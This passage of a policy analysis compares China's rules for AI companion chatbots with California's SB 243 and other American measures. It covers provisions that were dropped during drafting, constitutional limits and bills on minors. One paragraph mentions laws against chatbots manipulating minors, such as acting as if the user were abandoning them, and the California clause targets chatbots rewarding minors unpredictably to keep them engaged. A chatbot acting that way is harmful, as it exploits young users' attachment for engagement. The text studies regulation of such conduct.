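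A specifically Chinese motive is more likely to show in the two rules that have no equivalent in either state law, on dependence at any age and on human relationships. But the difference between the countries is smaller than it looks in the table, because California's law, like China's, lost some of its stricter provisions during drafting. As introduced in January 2025, SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbots more. Legislators removed the clause after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government action. They also removed compulsory outside audits after business groups complained about the cost.

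American lawmakers also face constitutional limits that the CAC does not. Xin points to court decisions that treat computer code as speech and protect how platforms select content, which makes it harder to regulate how a chatbot behaves. The law is still unsettled, however. According to Duan and colleagues, a federal court in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case about Character.AI, to accept that a chatbot's output is automatically protected speech. The lack of an American rule on adult dependence may therefore be due as much to courts and lobbying as to a difference in what legislators worry about.

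Other American measures come closer to China's. Laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect in January 2027 restrict some manipulative tactics towards minors, including a chatbot acting as if the user were abandoning it. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025 would have barred AI companions for minors altogether, which is stricter than Article 14.

China could still have had an extra reason for adopting similar rules. An official worried about births might support a break reminder that a colleague had copied from California to prevent suicides. Most of the text can be explained without that worry, because American laws contain similar rules, but this doesn't rule it out. If a concern about marriage did influence the rules, it most likely influenced the clause on human relationships, whose final wording protects friendships as much as marriages.
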